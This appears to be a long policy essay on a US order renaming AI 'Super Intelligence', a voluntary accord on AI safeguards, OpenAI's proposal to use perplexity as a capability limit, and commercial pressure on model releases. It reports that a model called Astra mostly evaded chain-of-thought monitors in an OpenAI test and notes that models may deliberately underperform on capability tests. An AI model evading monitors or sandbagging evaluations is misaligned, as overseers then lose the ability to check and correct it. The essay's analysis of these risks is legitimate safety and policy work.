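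Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave any details. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, sets out what the agency could do. Its staff could issue guidance, question companies whose filings use the old word, or define the term and treat similar ones as misleading. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with an analysis of what the switch would cost companies, and might then be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed on those grounds that the SEC could not force companies to state that their products had not been found free of minerals that finance war in the Congo region. American courts are more tolerant when the required words are factual and uncontroversial, but "super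 intelligence" does not meet that standard as a name for a spam filter.

California Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the federal order within a day, signing Executive Order N-10-26 on 30 September. The order, quoted in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, requires state agencies under his authority to say "Artificial Intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it, unless the law requires otherwise. According to the preamble, a new name cannot distract people from a failure to deal with the technology's risks. The order fixes only the name, although the announcement, Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), says it would "actually define" artificial intelligence. A company that sells the same software to both governments may now have to describe it in two ways.

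### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and Nvidia. The order doesn't mention the Accord. Arnold & Porter describe four layers of control in it:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into systems.
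- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The Accord is voluntary, though it suggests that turning the four layers into law may make sense "over time". The list includes no capability threshold and no conditions for withholding a model, so a signatory could carry out every step and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous. The outside auditor and the board committee are still useful, because without them the people who judge the safeguards may also be responsible for sales.

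A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter warn that regulators or private parties might sue a signatory for unfair or deceptive practices if it breaks its promise, and that the SEC might act if a public company's promise materially misled investors. Customers could also write the four layers into contracts, and courts might treat them as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed.

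The Accord's wording illustrates the substitution test. Its title contains "Super Intelligence", but the sentence about who should adopt the controls refers to every company "training and deploying frontier models". If that sentence had used "Super Intelligence" in the order's sense, the maker of a spam filter would need an external auditor and a special board committee.

### Which companies changed their language

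The order doesn't bind companies, so they could choose which word to use when they reported their third-quarter results in October. CNBC compared the earnings calls and found that Zuckerberg and Musk had switched to "superintelligence", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026) reports that, in the same comparison, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all kept "AI", and that Jassy said it more than a dozen times in his opening remarks.

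Company documents make Microsoft's position less clear. In the Korean news report *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, 문 (2026) counted eight uses of "SI" in Microsoft's letter to shareholders, which carries Nadella's name. The letter describes Microsoft as entering the SI era, where "AI era" would have meant the same, and raises the question of how it can produce the practical results that countries and companies want. SpaceX's quarterly report also uses "SI" for "AI", and Tesla's uses it in a product heading. The Free Press Journal reported that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has adopted the word on X.

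문 reports the view that pressure from Trump explains the change. That seems plausible for Musk, who corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event and, according to The Free Press Journal, said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. The explanation fits Zuckerberg less well, because his company had been using the word for more than a year before the order. EconoTimes found nothing in the records that connects either man's wording to the order.

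Companies also have a business reason to switch. If federal agencies won't acknowledge the old term, a company bidding for a federal contract has to consider which term to use in its proposal, and Arnold & Porter advise clients to choose carefully. The choice of word is therefore weak evidence about a company's technology. Alphabet kept "AI", although researchers at its subsidiary Google DeepMind published the most demanding definition of superintelligence. Tesla adopted "SI", but Musk said on the same call that its humanoid robots weren't yet using any advanced AI or SI, as 문 reported.

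The new name is less widely used outside these companies and the government. cash.ch's *Trump will Bezeichnung KI in US-Dokumenten verbieten*, a Swiss report, noted that American media still mostly wrote about artificial intelligence. The report also shows how the two senses merge in translation, because German has "Superintelligenz" for both the federal "Super Intelligence" and the technical "superintelligence", which English can distinguish in print.

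### Whether a label changes trust

The new name would matter more if it changed how people treat the technology. The best-known experiments on this tested older labels. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues ran two studies of how the public judges decision-making systems under different names, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The first asked 397 people what properties they associated with each term, and the second asked 622 people to evaluate systems in particular uses. The choice of term changed how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. The researchers concluded that someone could choose a term strategically to influence opinion.

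This makes it likely that "super intelligence" has some effect too, though not necessarily the one the administration wants. Users might trust a system more and check its answers less often. They might equally become more afraid of it, since many people know the word from warnings about losing control of AI. Tom's Guide suggests that the label could affect trust but gives no data.

The experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could show all participants the same assistant, call it "AI" for half of them and "super intelligence" for the other half, and record how many accept a wrong answer without checking it. If the rate were 50% under the old name and 60% under the new one, a study would need nearly 400 people in each group, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, nearly 800, is more than took part in either study by Langer and colleagues.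 Measuring what people do would also be better than asking whether they trust the system, because someone may say they distrust AI and still copy its answer.

### When praise becomes a misleading claim

Under American securities law, a company may not mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Courts don't usually treat vague praise like "world-class technology", which lawyers call puffery, as material, because no sensible investor relies on it. A specific claim that someone can check is more likely to count as material. In private lawsuits, a 1995 law also gives public companies some protection for forecasts, for example when they label a forecast as one and give meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong.

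The SEC applied these ideas to AI in 2024, in cases about what it called "AI washing". In March, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it could not do this. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC said was false. In June, the agency charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million through false statements, including claims about the company's use of AI.

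In all these cases the SEC could check a company's statement against the facts, such as whether it fed its clients' data into a model. None of the cases depended on how intelligent a system was. A developer that calls a real and capable model "superintelligence" would therefore raise a newer question, and could argue that the word is puffery. "We are entering the era of superintelligence" probably is puffery, but "Our model outperformed every doctor on this test" is a claim of fact, and "We will build superintelligence within three years" is a forecast.

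Stretching the word superintelligence gives a company some legal protection as well as publicity. The puffery defence should be weaker for a company that has defined the word, as Zuckerberg did for investors in 2025. If Meta now told investors that it had achieved superintelligence, they could hold it to his definition. But if it claimed only to offer personal superintelligence, it could answer that the phrase had always meant a helpful assistant.

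A rule of the kind Trump described would extend that protection to everyone. If every filing had to say "super intelligence", no investor could reasonably conclude from the word that a company had built anything unusual, and few could claim to have been misled by it. The SEC could still punish a company that falsely claimed to use the technology, as it did in 2024.

### The dispute over the name

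The administration mainly argues that the old name no longer fits the technology. According to the order, frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence; they amplify people's ingenuity and make new things possible in science and medicine. Names do go out of date, and "artificial" can mean "fake", as in artificial flowers, as well as "made by people", as in artificial light. A government may also reasonably want a term that doesn't invite people to dismiss something important.

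The new name also has a political reason. Hindustan Times, which printed the order, describes it as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% preferred stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The newspaper attributes the backlash to worries about electricity prices and jobs, neither of which a new name affects.

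Critics object that the word was already in use as a warning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the plan as rebranding AI with an existing term of art. The Free Press Journal reported that David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, said superintelligence refers to vastly superhuman AI that would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to control. If 1,000 AI products were on sale and only one was superintelligent in this sense, a regulator could use the word to identify which product to examine first. She could not do so with the order's meaning, which applies to all 1,000.

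The day after Trump's speech at the United Nations, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two progressive members of Congress wanted to prohibit superintelligence, by which they meant one type of AI. A voter who has learned the new official meaning of the word could think they want to ban all AI, including the software that routes ambulances.

Lawmakers can limit the confusion by defining the word in a bill, and specialists can use "artificial superintelligence" instead, as Google DeepMind's researchers do. Confusion is more likely in public debate, because petitions, speeches and opinion polls seldom include definitions.

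Kratsios's proposal could undo some of this stretching if it reserved "Super Intelligence" for systems that greatly exceed people across most cognitive work. But the order calls for a definition that reflects the abilities described in its opening section, which emphasizes amplifying human ingenuity. Tools can do that without being smarter than people, and spreadsheets have done so for decades.

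## Perplexity as a proposed limit

Setting limits with a number could avoid a dispute over words. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until their ability to monitor models reached a stated milestone. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and named perplexity as the most promising basis for shared thresholds. Neither text gives a value for the first limit.

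### How the score works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To score the model, a tester runs it on text that it did not see in training, notes the probability p that it gave to each token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is its exponential:

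perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Lower perplexity is better. According to ZeroEntropy's glossary entry *Perplexity*, the lowest possible value is 1, which a model gets only by being certain of every token and always right. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.223, 0.693 and 2.079. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.00, so the perplexity is about 2.71. A better model might give the same tokens 0.85, 0.6 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 0.76 and a perplexity of 2.14. More than two thirds of the first model's loss comes from the last token. Many tokens in any program, such as closing brackets, are easy to predict, so a good model improves its score mainly on the hard ones.

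The conversions here assume natural logarithms, because OpenAI treats log-perplexity as the same thing as cross-entropy loss, which training software normally calculates with them. Some writers use base 2 instead, including Lambert in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*. In base 2, a score of 0.99 would be a perplexity of 1.99 instead of 2.69, but the models would rank in the same order.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which Pachocki made his proposal, links particular scores to abilities. The typical probability in the table is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

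| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
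| Forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The forecast range happens to include a perplexity of exactly 2, but nothing in the mathematics makes new abilities more likely there.

All these scores are based on code from OpenAI's internal codebase. Hindustan Times describes the test data as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. The Free Press Journal reported that Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on scores from this data, though he conceded that code scores are a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

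### The case for limiting prediction

Pachocki starts from the view that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later steps, such as reinforcement learning, mostly draw them out. He describes the pretrained model as a compressor, because a program can use good predictions to store text in less space. For example, 1,000 tokens of code would take about 1,430 bits at GPT-3.5's score and about 1,100 at a score of 0.76. To predict code that well, a model has to pick up some of what the programmer knew, such as what a function is for and how the rest of the program will use it. Better prediction can therefore give a model abilities that nobody specifically trained it for.

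The urgency comes from AI's growing part in its own development. The loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026 than before, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. But AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", because simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years. He points to mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before one at about 0.76 began to solve them in quick succession.

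He doesn't expect monitoring to keep up, even with help from AI. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher whom thezvi quotes, put the concern more simply: clever ideas lower perplexity, lower perplexity means a better model, and better models have more clever ideas. People should not race through that loop and end up with models they can't monitor or control.

Developers have strong reason to watch pretraining closely, even if they doubt that perplexity explains each new ability. Capability tests are of little use during pretraining, but developers can measure prediction error throughout. A limit on prediction error could take effect months before a capability test would produce useful results.

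### Two proposals without a number

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit, states what developers must achieve before passing it, and eventually adds a series of later limits. One such achievement, he suggests, would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Astra mostly evaded these monitors in one of OpenAI's tests.

"A successor" is still too vague to test. An agreement might instead require monitors to catch 95% of concealed misbehaviour in an agreed set of trials, without flagging more than a certain share of innocent work. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, a developer could declare the milestone reached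 when it wants to continue, or deny it when it wants a rival to stop.

Altman and Brockman argue more broadly in their essay of 30 November that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits they propose on AI's lead over people could rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, the first of which concerns whether people can still monitor the models.

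The demand for safeguards resembles the developers' existing safety frameworks, except that every company would use the same thresholds. The limit on the gap between AI and people is new, because it would apply even to a model with excellent safeguards. It is also much harder to define. If human capabilities include what people can do with AI tools, each new model would raise the limit for the next one, but if they don't, the limit would hardly move for decades.

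NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman acknowledged that this was a high-level idea and that "the details will matter a lot". He expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress first, and society to decide later how much smarter than people AI should become. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay gives governments no specific role and doesn't describe what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, but wants the law, not an agreement between companies, to determine when development may continue.

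### Comparing one developer with another

Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 (a perplexity of 2.27) for a model called MAI-2 Base, and said this put it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test data, and the two companies' models divide text into the same tokens, so the scores are directly comparable. In October, Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) had reported that Microsoft finished pretraining the model, which the article called MAI-Base-2, in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips and had not yet finished post-training.

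Few pairs of developers could make such a comparison, because most use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 1,000-byte file. Model A's tokenizer divides it into 250 tokens, and the model's loss averages 0.80 per token. Model B's tokenizer divides it into 200 longer tokens, and the model's loss averages 1.00. Both models have a total loss of 200, so they predict the file equally well. Model B's average is higher because longer tokens are harder to guess.

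Suleyman suggested that developers might switch to bits per byte, which spreads the total loss over the length of the original file:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × tokens) / (ln 2 × bytes)

Both models then score 0.29. The same correction may matter when comparing OpenAI's own models. thezvi mentions a concern that the published curve does not account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer split the code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and the curve would understate the real progress.

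Bits per byte can't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on a lot of code in OpenAI's style would do better on OpenAI's files than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. A fair test would need varied text that no developer had trained on, and probably a neutral body to run it. That body would also need access to base models, which companies rarely let outsiders use. Microsoft's measurement shows that a rival can use OpenAI's test, but it doesn't confirm the scores OpenAI reported for its own models.

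### Progress that the score misses

OpenAI's own list of weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces, begins with the difficulty of comparing developers, but the most serious item is that perplexity doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. The score measures a model's immediate guess at the next token, so it doesn't improve when the model learns to reason for an hour before answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares more training to better intuition and more computing at the time of use to more methodical thought, and perplexity measures something close to the intuition.

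thezvi reads OpenAI's published curve as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-5.2-Codex, presumably built on the same base as GPT-5.2, came close to OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks. If the curve is right, developers could take a base model not much better than GPT-4 most of the way to a dangerous level without the proposed limit registering any change.

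Supporters can reply that nobody proposes to use perplexity alone. Pachocki's limits would use "perplexity and other measurements", and Altman and Brockman also mention other evaluations. Post-training also might only bring out what a base model already contains, in which case a limit on pretraining would eventually limit everything else. But nobody knows how much is left to bring out of existing base models, and a limit would give developers a strong reason to find out.

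No one foresaw which ability would appear at which score, either. Pachocki says this himself, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about OpenAI's graph. A regulator reading the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 would therefore expect something important but not know whether it will be greater skill in chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI adds that it may not be testing for the abilities that emerge.

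It is also unclear whether lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics. As thezvi notes, the two went together, but nearly everything about the models was improving over time. OpenAI could test this by giving several of its base models identical post-training and the same open problems. A sharp improvement near 0.76 would support Pachocki's account. If the older base models also began to solve the problems, the newer training methods would explain more of the jump.

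### How precise the number is

OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1.5, a test on 10,000 independent tokens would have a margin of error of about 0.03 either way, which is more than the width of the range from 0.68 to 0.70. A margin of 0.005 would take about 350,000 tokens, and more in practice because tokens in the same file are not independent. Comparing two models on the same text is more precise, since hard passages raise both scores, but a fixed limit depends on each model's score alone.

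The scale is harder to interpret because its floor, the lowest possible loss, is unknown. Some details of any program are arbitrary, such as the name a programmer gives to a variable, so even an ideal model could not reach a loss of zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a drop of 0.08, would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error. A drop of the same size from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error remaining at that point. If the floor were 0.30 instead, the later drop would remove only 17%. Developers negotiating a limit would not know which case applied, and a difference of a few hundredths could matter far more near the floor.

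A lower perplexity score doesn't always mean more correct answers either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes this objection to researchers at Google DeepMind, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes it mathematically. If a model becomes more confident, its perplexity gets worse unless its accuracy rises enough to match.

For example, suppose a test has two possible answers to each question. One model is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident, and its loss is 0.69. Another is right only 80% of the time and always 80% confident, and its loss is 0.50. The less accurate model has the lower perplexity because confident mistakes add so much to the loss. Reducing the first model's confidence to 90% would lower its loss to 0.33 without changing any answers.

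This matters more once the score becomes a limit, because developers normally want the lowest score they can get, but a company near the limit would want its model to appear worse at prediction than it is. It could leave the model overconfident, choose a tokenizer with longer tokens, or move some training into a later stage that the agreement didn't cover. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the boundary between pretraining and what follows. An agreement could address the first two by adjusting the model's confidence before scoring and measuring the score in bits per byte. The third would require a definition of pretraining that still works when training methods change, which is much harder to write.

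### Compute and capability tests

Training compute, which European and Californian law already use, is much easier than perplexity for regulators to check independently. Training a frontier model requires enormous quantities of chips and electricity, which regulators can track without seeing the model, and known relationships between scale and performance let them predict roughly what a training run will produce. Caputo (2025) attributes much of the appeal of regulating by scale to these conditions. A regulator could notice an undeclared data centre, but would have to rely on the company to report its model's perplexity.

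Perplexity works better than compute as a limit when training methods improve. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the chips, the compute figure falls by half but the model's prediction error stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus argued, in a personal capacity, that perplexity is a much better basis for pacing development than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater efficiency. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

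Capability tests measure the abilities people fear, including the effects of post-training and tools. According to thezvi, Anthropic prefers them but has not named a concrete metric as an alternative. These tests become less useful as models improve. Pachocki notes that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas perplexity has stayed usable. A model may also deliberately underperform on a capability test. This is probably less of a problem with perplexity in a base model, since pretraining rewards only accurate prediction.

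Perplexity is therefore easiest to defend as a trigger for closer examination. Developers could agree to run a full set of capability and monitoring tests on any base model below a certain score, before training it further and again after post-training. If the score were badly chosen, some testing would be wasted or start late, whereas a limit set at the wrong score could stop harmless work or permit a dangerous model. Developers would still need separate rules for improvements to models above the chosen score, as GPT-5.2 illustrates.

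thezvi also argues that developers should publish their scores now, even if outsiders can't compare them, because the change from one model to the next within a company is informative in itself. This asks much less of them than a limit does. Microsoft has committed itself to sharing its pretraining progress, but that is not a commitment to stop at any particular score.

### Whether a score could define superintelligence

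Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ", but the comparison is flawed. An IQ score places a person within a population, so someone with a score of 130 has done better than about 98% of people. A log-perplexity of 0.76 doesn't show where a model stands relative to people, which is necessary for setting a limit on how far AI may exceed them.

Testing people on the same task would not supply the limit. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had volunteers predict the next token in ordinary text, and the volunteers did worse than even small language models of the time. By that standard, AI surpassed people before it could reliably write a working program. Predicting tokens better than people do evidently has little to do with exceeding them at thinking in general.

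The score also does not meet the requirements of the technical definition of superintelligence, because it involves no comparison with humans and covers only one kind of text. If superintelligence were defined by a threshold of 0.70, a base model that scored 0.65 would qualify even if, without post-training, it could not finish a simple task that someone gave it. A system built on a base model that scored 0.91 would not qualify, even if it outperformed every human expert when given enough time to reason.

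Developers could still try to connect perplexity scores to human performance by recording which models beat which experts at which tasks. The record would become unreliable whenever post-training improved, because the same base model would then beat more experts. Developers can use perplexity to tell whether pretraining is progressing and roughly how fast, but they can measure how far a finished system surpasses people only by testing it against them.

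## Commercial pressure and how it acts on a release

A release is under commercial pressure if its date, safeguards or scope (who gets the model and which of its functions they can use) would have been different without rivals, investors or revenue targets. Developers that agreed to a limit on perplexity would still compete for customers, staff and capital, as they do under their own capability thresholds.

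This definition compares the actual release with the one the same people would have made without the pressure, given the same model and test results. Suppose a company plans two more weeks of tests, hears a rival will launch on Monday, and launches on Sunday instead. The rival's plan changed both the release date and the amount of testing. If the company had already been due to finish its tests on Saturday and launch on Sunday, the rival's plan would have had no effect. Wanting to make money is not enough to meet the definition, since nearly every release has that motive.

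A company can be under commercial pressure without acting in bad faith. Test results are often ambiguous, and honest managers may read them more generously when a delay is expensive. They may also believe that a late release would let a more careless rival take the market. A release made under pressure can also turn out to be safe.

Delaying a release can cost a developer a lot of revenue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, which is about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, each week of extra testing would cost the company about $129 million in revenue.

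### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition could erode safety. In the model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

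A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the race settles where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With n teams, each then chooses:

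s = μ / (n × e)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams will each choose a precaution level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. Five teams will each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If there are two teams and e falls to 0.25, both take complete precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

If the teams know each other's skill, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is:

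s = lead / e

With a lead of 0.3 and e still at 0.5, the leader sets its precautions at 0.6. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own precautions below 0.3, and it has no reason to, because it already values the leader's victory at 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader has to drop its precautions to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 90%. Knowing more about each other makes the race more dangerous on average, with a risk of 67% across all possible leads between two teams, compared with 50% when they know nothing.

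This result raises a concern about OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the model, giving competitors that information would increase the risk. But the model's teams cannot make agreements, and real companies have to share some measure of their progress if they want to agree on a limit.

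The result also assumes that the winner takes the whole prize, every precaution slows a team down, each team chooses only once, and no customer or court punishes carelessness. Few of these assumptions hold for an ordinary product launch. A company that launches second can still earn billions, and it will compete again a few months later. The model fits better if the prize is AI that automates AI research, because the first company to build it might keep extending its lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's share-listing filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement.

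### Whether the market rewards caution

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". A company shows that a responsible practice is workable and benefits from it, which gives rivals a reason to copy it. In a follow-up to his September essay on pacing AI, quoted by thezvi, Amodei gives recruitment as his main example. Many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

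Customers may reward caution too. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. Careless testing can also be expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may discover some abilities only after release and have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". Courts may make developers pay for harm. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

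These incentives protect customers more than they protect other people. A bank that buys a model will notice if the model deletes files or ignores instructions. The bank has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon, and the filter may block some of the bank's own requests.

Liability has a similar gap because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but a company worth $1.5 trillion would expect to lose at most $1.5 billion. Amodei thinks AI needs regulation in addition to liability.

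An accident can also hurt the developer's competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any developer's model could damage the whole industry's reputation. This gives each company a good reason to want stricter rules for everyone. It also means a careful company may suffer for a rival's mistake, which reduces what it gains from being careful.

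thezvi's objection is more basic. To set an example at the frontier, Anthropic has to stay there, so it encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If the best practices are still inadequate, this is a bad bargain. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. Anthropic has long thought otherwise. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described its belief in 2023 that leading on safety required building advanced models.

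Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. One good example is its decision in 2022 to hold back the first version of Claude, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, partly to avoid setting off a race. thezvi accepts that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices but says that at other times it doesn't. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) found that the company told investors it expected the market to reward safe AI but described the returns on its safety spending as unclear.

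### Where pressure enters

Pressure often shortens testing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that the team had not skimped on them but had decided not to work that way again. The launch date evidently limited the time for testing, though the Post did not establish that OpenAI chose the date because of Google's conference.

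In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's next models had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to more efficient, automated tests. That explanation is plausible for questions a computer can mark, but less so for abilities that experts have to discover by hand.

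OpenAI has since taken almost four weeks to reach a firm finding on Astra, and its agreement with outside evaluators lets them study models before a launch date limits their time. But the UK AI Security Institute still ran out of time with Astra. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic acknowledged new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

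Commercial pressure can also lead developers to delay or skip system cards. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, almost three months after it launched the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, explaining that the initial release had been experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations may be sincere, but users had access to all three models without a card. A late card also leaves outsiders no chance to object before the release. Such a gap could now violate California's SB 53.

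A company can also change its rules shortly before it has to apply them. Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that the company had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The updated policy contained thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic replied that it had already changed the level system in October 2024, in which case the approaching launch probably does not explain that change.

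Another edit in the May update is harder to separate from the launch. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noticed that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights. Without the edit, Anthropic might have had to delay Opus 4 or admit that it fell short of its own standard. Even with no launch planned, though, Anthropic might have made the edit because it concluded that no company could yet meet the stricter version.

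OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released two models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day. Version 2 dropped persuasion from the risks it covered, but this probably didn't affect the launch, because OpenAI had rated earlier models only Medium for persuasion and the old version allowed release at that level.

Version 2 also contains a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its own rules in response to rivals. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

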